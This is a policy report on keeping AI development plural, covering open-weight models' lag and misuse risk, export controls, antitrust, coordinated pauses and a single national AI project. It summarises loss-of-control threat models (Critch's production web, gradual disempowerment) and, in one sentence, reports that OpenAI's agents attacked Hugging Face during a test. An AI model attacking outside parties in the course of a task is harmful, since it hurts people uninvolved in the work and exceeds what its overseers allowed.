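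Suppose 100 people without expertise attempt some harmful task. With a search engine, 10 of them succeed, and with a weak open-weight model, 12 do. The model's marginal risk is 2 extra successes, and a company could reasonably release it for its benefits. If 40 succeed with a much stronger model, its marginal risk is 30. Evidence from 2024 that open models were fairly harmless therefore provides little information about the models of 2026.

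The comparison also changes after every release. If a rival has already published a model that lets 38 people succeed, publishing one that lets 40 succeed adds only 2. Each company can truthfully say its own release makes little difference, even as a series of such releases raises the number from 10 to 40. This is a serious weakness of judging each release separately by its marginal risk. It also means the least careful developer sets the baseline for the others, much as Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral set the pace for Dr. Good.

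Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used an open DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. This doesn't show how much risk open models add, because some of those hackers would have attacked anyway with other tools. A comparison with closed models, whose developers can still block misuse, is better evidence. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by June 2026 two security firms had found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering software flaws.

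Z.ai itself acted as if the risk had changed. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and in August it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It admitted that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release. Two weeks is a short head start, given how few of the flaws reported through Glasswing had public fixes after seven months.

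### How far open models trail

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026, its researchers Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. To calculate the lag for each day up to May 28, they found the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the days since.

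"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 at its release on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind by the strict test.

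Epoch AI also found an average score gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That estimate may be too high, since private testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance. Unreleased models from closed labs could widen the gap further, but Epoch AI can't count them.

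AISI measured only hacking ability, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

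The second measure was how well a model could break into simulated networks by itself. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

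These networks also lacked active defenders, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-run company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

CAISI, a US government center, reached a similar result for general ability. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Three groups using different tests agree on a lag of several months, which makes a gap of years very unlikely, though none of them can say whether the lag will last.

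### What a short lag means

A short lag should reassure people worried about one company dominating everyone else because, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, it leaves the leader less time to attack. If rivals need two months to prepare a defense, the leader has a year to complete its attack with a ten-month lag, but only six months with a four-month lag.

That calculation assumes that somebody with enough computers uses the open model for defense, and that a month brings the same amount of progress in every period. If the leader's AI greatly sped up its own research, a four-month lag could become an enormous gap in ability. Kokotajlo wanted rivals within three months of the frontier during such a speedup, and the open models of 2026 missed his target even in calmer conditions.

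The lag between closed and open models gives people worried about misuse time to prepare. If open models followed April's Claude Mythos Preview by four to seven months, anyone could have run a comparable model without Anthropic's restrictions starting sometime between August and November.

AISI warned against making that forecast because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and its results don't show whether open models will repeat them. The evidence since then is mixed. Z.ai reported in August that, in its own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning them into working attacks. A closed model may score below its real ability if it refuses some hacking tasks.

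Each month cut from the lag between closed and open-weight models makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also gives hospitals and volunteer software maintainers one month less to fix the security flaws that the newest closed models have found. The lag is the same for criminals as for everyone else, because they all download the same files.

### Who supplies open models now

Meta no longer leads the open-weight movement that Zuckerberg championed. In his 2024 essay he wrote that Llama could become the industry standard by staying open "generation after generation". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through Meta's online service. In August Meta released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open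 weights. Meta decides model by model whether to publish the weights.

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not of Gemini. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about nine points below the company's closed GPT-5.

The strongest open models come from China, mainly from Z.ai (which makes GLM), Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could by August 2026 do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic successful. American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb runs its customer service partly on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing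 US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Europe's main supplier is the French company Mistral, which has published weights since 2023 but also sells closed models. CAISI's judgment of GLM-5.2 implies that in June it was probably ahead of all other developers' open models, including Mistral's. Since March, Mistral has been part of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, in which several AI companies pool data, research and computing power to build open frontier models. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia benefits because wider use of open AI increases its chip sales.

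Some of the Chinese progress may depend on distilling closed American models, which means training a model on their outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was also distilled, but haven't proved it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation in October. If the lawmakers are right and such defenses work, the lag could widen even if no Chinese company decides to release less. Models distilled from the same American system could also inherit its flaws, which would make them poorer checks on one another.

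### What governments have done about open weights

The United States has mostly not restricted its own open-weight models. When it adopted export controls on model weights in January 2025, it excluded open-weight models (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips*), and it withdrew the whole rule that May. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release is most valuable for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. It makes more sense as an attempt to help American developers compete with Chinese ones.

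The restrictions that Washington and Beijing have adopted or proposed concern the movement of models and chips between countries. The table shows the status of the main ones at the beginning of December 2026.

| Government | Measure | Status | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration before exporting listed AI technology | In force since October 16 | Covers licensing of listed model weights abroad |
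| China | Export licenses for the weights of leading models | Proposed | Could delay or block some releases |
| China | Export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure | Proposed | Discourages strong hacking abilities in released models |
| US | Exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies | In force | Limits official use, not downloads |
| US | Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure | Recommended by two House committee chairmen | Would reduce demand |
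| US | Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion | Would discourage use |
| US | Limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | Interim rule, announced in November | Restricts computing power, not weights |

China's proposal matters most for plurality because it would directly affect the supply of open-weight models. On October 16 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licenses to export the core technology, including the weights, of any model that meets one of three conditions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the conditions as training with at least 10^26 computing operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten in certain abilities.

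The computing threshold wouldn't have covered earlier Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the limit. The ranking condition is much more likely to apply, and it would cover exactly the models that keep the lag short.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release. This covers copies already in circulation but not a new model that its developer hasn't yet released. The ministry has offered "automatic authorization" for open-source technology and promised immediate clearance once a company files the paperwork. Shivam cites the analyst Alex Colville, who says it's unclear how this would work in practice. The rule would barely affect open releases if clearance is automatic, but officials could block a release if they have discretion to withhold clearance.

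The registration duty is already binding. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing weights to foreign users as an example of what companies must register. The licensing rules were still a proposal on December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

By November, American officials had not punished Chinese AI companies, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two chairmen behind the House recommendations are both Republicans. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the chairmen will lose their posts in January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it unclear what the new majority will do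 about AI. Congress has also considered legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### A supply that can stop

Chinese companies were already releasing less before the rules took effect. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen without weights. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of new models before launching them. Removing dangerous skills before release is good for safety, which Tencent's chief scientist cited as a concern. But withholding weights altogether could weaken open models as a check on concentrated AI, because Qwen is one of the most downloaded open model families in the world.

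Ding and Anderson present these changes as following the government's proposal, but they don't show that the proposal caused Alibaba's decision. Alibaba may just want to charge for its best model. The House committees believe that Chinese companies gave models away to make foreign customers dependent and have now begun charging them. Either explanation gives users less reason to expect that the next model will be released openly.

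Companies release weights because it serves their interests at the time. Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that Meta didn't want to depend on a rival's AI the way it had depended on Apple's phones, and that giving Llama away cost Meta little because selling access to models wasn't its business. Neither reason commits Meta to giving away a model that cost billions of dollars and that customers would pay for.

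Existing open models are permanent, but plurality at the frontier lasts only as long as companies keep releasing new weights. If every developer stopped tomorrow, a four-month lag behind the best closed models would grow to about sixteen months in a year. People could still use and adapt the models they have, but few could afford to train a new one from scratch.

Counting companies also overstates how varied the present supply is. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with one another, but one ministry can require all four to ask permission before releasing a model, which potentially gives them a single controller at that point. Washington could do something similar to American developers. Its order against Fable 5 showed that it was willing to treat access to a model as an export.

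Open weights would be a stronger check if the leading releases came from several countries and from organizations with different reasons to publish. The Nemotron Coalition partly meets this condition, since it includes Mistral and India's Sarvam as well as American companies. But Nvidia organizes it, supplies the chips its members need, and is buying the site where most of the world finds open models.

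## Competition policy: keeping AI developers numerous by law

Governments could block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, lets them stop mergers, punish companies that abuse a dominant position and forbid rivals from colluding. It appeals to people who want AI to stay plural because it doesn't depend on a company choosing to share.

### Why AI tends toward a few companies

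In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe the AI industry as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, in which each layer supplies the one above. They find concentration both within and across layers.

The chip layer has the fewest competitors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia sells more than half of the graphics chips used in AI data centers. Much AI software also relies on Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, so moving to another chip can mean rewriting code. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have most of the cloud market, because few other companies can afford enough data centers.

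The market for AI models concentrates because a developer pays for training once and can then serve many users. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, where one company can supply the market more cheaply than several. They expect competition to stay intense among models behind the frontier.

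Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year to serve to each user. In its first year, a company with 10 million users spends $120 per user, one with 500 million spends $22, and one with a billion spends $21. The small company can't compete on price, but the two large ones have nearly equal costs per user. Training costs therefore keep out small entrants more reliably than they produce a single winner, at least while the market grows as fast as the cost of training.

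User data could leave the market with a single dominant AI developer. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a loop in which more users provide more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. If usage improves the model strongly enough relative to how quickly old data lose their value, the industry drifts toward monopoly even if nobody breaks the law. Early models learned mostly from public data, which kept the loop weak, but training on users' feedback strengthens it. The result is theoretical, and it matters only if rivals can't get similar data elsewhere.

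A company that supplies models to application makers can copy their products. Companies that already own a popular search engine or phone operating system can also make their own AI the default.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the arguments for natural monopoly based on high fixed costs, network effects and existing concentration. The 2026 market supports them so far, since several companies have models near the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, adds that concentration alone doesn't prove market power, because a company may have won more customers by being efficient.

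That caution is right for antitrust cases, but safety is a separate question. Two companies that compete fiercely on price may give customers a good deal, yet control of AI would still rest with only two developers. A competition authority could reasonably leave such a market alone, while someone who relies on plurality for safety would want more developers.

### How each tool would keep AI plural

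A startup that wants to build a general model has to rent chips, raise money, reach customers and avoid being absorbed by a larger company.

Merger control lets authorities review a takeover and block it if it would harm competition. Companies have gotten around this by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying the rival. In 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the employees of the AI startup Inflection, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the European Commission made no decision because of limits on its jurisdiction, while the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it. Merger control also can't keep a startup in business if it runs out of money.

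Separation of layers would prohibit a company in one layer from owning a business in another, as American law once barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A cloud company that also sells models has a reason to give competing developers worse service, and separation would remove that reason. But Amazon and Google have funded much of Anthropic's growth, and Microsoft has funded much of OpenAI's, so cutting those ties could leave fewer frontier developers unless the money came from elsewhere.

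A non-discrimination duty is milder because it lets a dominant supplier stay in several layers, provided it serves everyone on the same terms. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that US investigators have asked whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and a newer kind of processor. The duty would forbid such a bargain, so the startup could get chips without buying the rest, though the chips would be no cheaper.

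Interoperability rules require products to work with those of competitors. If customers could move their records and connected apps from one AI assistant to another, a startup could win them over without asking them to set everything up again. These rules can be slow to work. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes such duties on large platforms. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission had issued 56 formal interoperability requests to one mobile platform under the Act, and none had produced a working technical solution.

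Governments can also supply computing power or models themselves. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer to researchers in 2025, and Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, the same year. Public developers put some AI under the control of institutions with different motives from companies, which private competition can't do. But Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, while leading companies train on 100,000 or more, and it relies on the same supplier, Nvidia.

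Vipra and Korinek also plan for these tools failing at the frontier. In that case, they propose that antitrust authorities stop a dominant developer from extending its monopoly into applications, and that regulators set standards for its models, including safety standards. This would preserve many application companies, but not the many independent models that Altman hoped would restrain a bad one.

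### Buterin's proposal to mandate diffusion

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that organizations used to face two natural limits on their size. Large ones were clumsy, and their knowledge spread as employees left and competitors copied products. Digital technology weakens the second limit, because a company can let millions of people use a product without letting any of them inspect or change it. He therefore proposes that governments go further than policing monopolies and mandate diffusion, the spread of knowledge and control from leaders to followers.

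His examples include the EU's rule requiring a common charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, and software licenses that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code. He also suggests a tax on products based on how proprietary they are, modeled on the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. A company that shared its technology openly would pay nothing.

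Buterin also favors what the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, which means building something that works with a company's product without the company's permission. For instance, an outside developer could offer a different app for reading a social network and let the user's own AI filter the posts. Unlike the European requests, this approach does not require the dominant company to cooperate.

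The danger of spreading AI technology depends on what spreads. When an engineer changes jobs or a company opens its chatbot's interface, competitors benefit but the public doesn't gain a weapon. A tax on secrecy, though, would also push a company to publish the weights of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and nobody could take them back. Buterin relies on d/acc to make a world with such public weights safe, so his mandate must not spread technology faster than the defenses develop. Exempting dangerous models would solve much of this problem, but it would also exempt the models that give their owners the most power.

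### What authorities did in 2025 and 2026

Authorities in all three jurisdictions examined AI companies, but they mostly reported, warned or restricted conduct.

| Authority | Date | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | January 2025 | Cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff report, no enforcement |
| UK CMA | March 2025 | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | Decided it was not a merger it could investigate |
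| US federal court | September 2025 | Google's search monopoly | Limits on contracts and a duty to share data, but no breakup; appeals pending |
| European Commission | April 2026 | Draft merger guidelines | Would allow closer scrutiny of deals to hire AI teams |
| US federal court | September 2026 | Google's advertising technology | Conduct rules, but no forced sale of its ad exchange |
| US Department of Justice | Late 2026 | Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | Inquiry, no decision |

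The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained a share of the developers' profits or revenue and certain rights to be consulted, and that the developers had promised to spend much of the invested money on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

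The Google search case bears most directly on AI. The Justice Department first asked the court to make Google give up its investments in AI companies, including a stake in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. Judge Amit Mehta then refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He saw AI chatbots as a new source of competition for Google, which made him more reluctant to break it up. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he denied Google's request to suspend part of the judgment during the appeals.

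Nvidia confirmed its agreement to buy Hugging Face on September 3, 2026, for about $12.9 billion. The site hosts over three million models and has 18 million users. Nvidia's rivals worry that it will favor its own chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not need Nvidia chips to build on the site, but The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) describes the suspicion that models there might still run fastest on Nvidia chips. Favoritism would be hard to prove, because Nvidia could get the same result by putting more effort into its own software.

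Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Their wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and may not lead to any action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and European authorities may also review it.

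These authorities acted on concerns about prices, innovation, access and customers' freedom to switch, and none gave the risk of an AI catastrophe as a reason. A Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss Nvidia but said that the department would prioritize the "advancement of Super Intelligence". Supporters of plurality may welcome the results, but they can't expect courts to choose remedies that suit their purpose. A judge who finds that four developers provide enough competition has no reason to ask whether the four share a flaw.

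### When rivalry is the danger

The main objection to this approach is that competition can cause the harm plurality is supposed to prevent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, makes AI's risks more acute.

A simple game shows how adding rivals can make a disaster more likely. The first lab to release a new model wins a prize worth 100, and every lab loses 100 if there is a disaster. The chance of disaster is 1% if the winner tested its model and 10% if it didn't, but a lab that skips testing always finishes ahead of those that test. A lone lab will test, because its average payoff is 99 if it tests and 90 if it doesn't.

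With two labs, each gets 49 if both test (half the prize, minus an expected loss of 1). If only one tests, the careful lab gets −10 and the other gets 90. If both skip the tests, each gets 40. Each lab gets more by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested. With five labs, each gets 19 if all test, while a lab that alone skips still gets 90.

Rules can change the payoffs without reducing the number of labs. If only the lab at fault paid for a disaster, two labs would both prefer to test once the cost exceeded about 530. With five labs, the cost would have to exceed about 820. Liability can therefore make rivalry safer, but more rivals require a larger penalty, and no company could pay for the worst disasters.

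The lone lab's caution also depends on how much it would lose in a disaster. If it would lose only 10, testing would save it 0.9 on average, and it would skip any test that cost more than that. A monopolist has more time to be careful, but it may have less reason to be, particularly if no competitor offers a safer product.

Mark Zuckerberg argues that customers give developers a reason to make AI safe, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he compares refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe with refusing to make better cars at all. Customers can stop using a model that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to drop one that harms third parties, such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test it had no part in.

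#### Losing control without a takeover

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower failure in 2021, which he called the "production web". It begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies move faster when they let the software manage staff directly, so others have to copy them or fall behind. Mostly automated companies start trading with one another in materials, construction and machinery, and eventually they need nothing from human-run companies. Workers leave with generous payments, and consumers get cheap goods.

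In Critch's scenario, automated companies pursue something like maximum production, and their dealings become too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. By the time people realize that this goal conflicts with their survival, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. Production then uses up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines don't, although no single AI has seized power. Critch points out that antitrust law would help little, because American courts judge companies largely by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers do very well for most of the scenario.

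Jan Kulveit and colleagues generalized the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both must take some account of what those people want. If AI takes over these roles, the need disappears. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from drones has less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens.

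When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. People with little economic weight have less influence over politics, and a government that doesn't need them is less likely to protect their share of the economy. Competition makes this harder to stop, because any company or country that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose to one that doesn't. This process doesn't require an AI that lies or plots, and breaking up the largest AI company wouldn't interrupt it.

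When Critch published his story, Paul Christiano replied that it depends on the individual AIs being badly aligned. He argued that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would warn them if its plans endangered their lives, and they would pay to avoid that. This is a strong reply to the ending of the story, where everyone dies, but a weaker one to the earlier stages. Each shareholder may understand the danger and still see that one company's restraint would change nothing, like the labs in the game above.

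A monopoly wouldn't avoid Kulveit's problem either. One company that automated the economy would have no more need for workers than fifty companies would, and it would face less pressure to share the proceeds. Competition determines how quickly people lose their usefulness, but what they keep afterwards depends on ownership, taxes and political rights. Those are for a government that can set rules for all the competitors to decide, so the objection is strongest against plurality without such a government.

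### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

Antitrust law protects plurality by keeping competitors independent. But if racing makes many developers careless, the same law may forbid the obvious remedy, an agreement to slow down.

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On July 28, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

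On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He conceded that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that a footnote to his proposal mentioned antitrust waivers.

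The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a pause among AI developers is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

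*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several designs for a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Most of the designs come from a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, since there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may continue |
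| Each lab contracts with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Uncertain | Stronger, if the labs obey |
| The labs sign an agreement to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Strong, if they can verify it |
| A law requires labs to pause | Largely removed | Strong within that country |

The features that make an agreement effective also make it easier to prosecute. Verification, a duty to notify the other parties and penalties for violations are all good evidence that competitors made a binding deal.

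Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

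Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output overall. He would also defend them under a doctrine that permits restrictions that are part of a wider, legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs chose their words badly and could have announced joint work on safety protocols, then let slower releases follow from it. But courts are suspicious of joint standards because they can discourage companies from exceeding them. The European Commission, for example, fined carmakers about $1 billion for cooperating on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the law required.

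On September 18, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on Amodei's essay and on other executives' public support for it. The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that the companies can't lawfully respond by restricting competition. The case may fail because endorsing a proposal isn't the same as making an agreement, but defending against it will be expensive either way.

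By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The title quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like an attempt to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), who write from the other side of politics, call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

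Officials of both parties say that the companies don't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any lab with a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. That statement is a good model for warning a competitor about a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't cover promises about when to release a product. The officials are probably right about joint safety research, but they leave open the harder question of whether companies may agree to a pause.

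Regulators could respond with guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, before the dispute, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance or quick official opinions on specific plans. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance would tell companies what federal agencies intend to do, but it wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September.

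Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order to pause aren't conspiring. Amodei also prefers regulation, since it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that only large companies could afford to comply. Congress could reduce that danger by regulating only developers who train the most powerful models, which would exempt startups until they came close to the frontier. It couldn't bind Chinese developers, who would have time to catch up if American companies paused.

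## One national AI project or several, and deterrence between states

The US government could merge the leading AI companies' researchers and chips into one project that it led or closely supervised, instead of regulating many developers. This would deliberately end plurality among American developers, but supporters argue that it would make AI safer.

### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected the US government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. He imagined national security officials effectively running a joint venture of AI labs and cloud companies, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its weapons makers than to a formal takeover. In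 November 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project for AI (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). In late 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies.

Security is the strongest reason to merge AI projects, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project would face foreign espionage and sabotage. Chinese factories make key components of American data centers, and moving that production and Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States would take years. A merged project would buy from the same factories at first, but it could concentrate the country's best security staff on one set of buildings and models.

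A merged project would also have no domestic rival, so it would have less reason to skip safety tests. And if pooling the country's chips sped up American AI, the project could pause for longer when the technology became dangerous. With an eight-month lead over China, it could pause for at most eight months before China caught up. If pooling chips extended the lead to twelve months, it could pause for up to a year.

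### What a merger would change

Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, examines these claims one at a time in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concluded that nobody should be confident that merging the projects would be good, and guessed that doing so would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power.

They agree that a merger would reduce racing among domestic companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow rival companies without a merger. Rivalry also does some good, because companies look for faults in one another's models, and some publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors.

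The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. An American merger could prompt Beijing to merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or to slow American work by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. Suppose pooling chips adds four months to an eight-month American lead, but China's own merger shortens it by three months and American bureaucracy by two. The lead would then be seven months, one month shorter than before the mergers.

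A merged project could waste even a longer lead for political reasons. If a government creates the project to beat China, its leaders will find it hard to pause at the crucial moment and let China catch up. I think this is Forethought's best point about racing, because the case for merging depends on the project using its lead to pause.

The risk of theft depends on the number of projects as well as how well each one is defended. Suppose three projects each have an independent 20% chance of losing their weights to a foreign spy agency. The chance of at least one theft is about 49%. A single project would attract more determined attacks, but even if those doubled its risk to 40%, merging would still lower the overall risk. But if government protection could cut each separate project's risk to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would be only 27%, and merging would make theft more likely.

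The disagreement is largely about whether the government can protect several companies well. Forethought's researchers see no reason why it couldn't, but admit that they aren't security experts. They also expect a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

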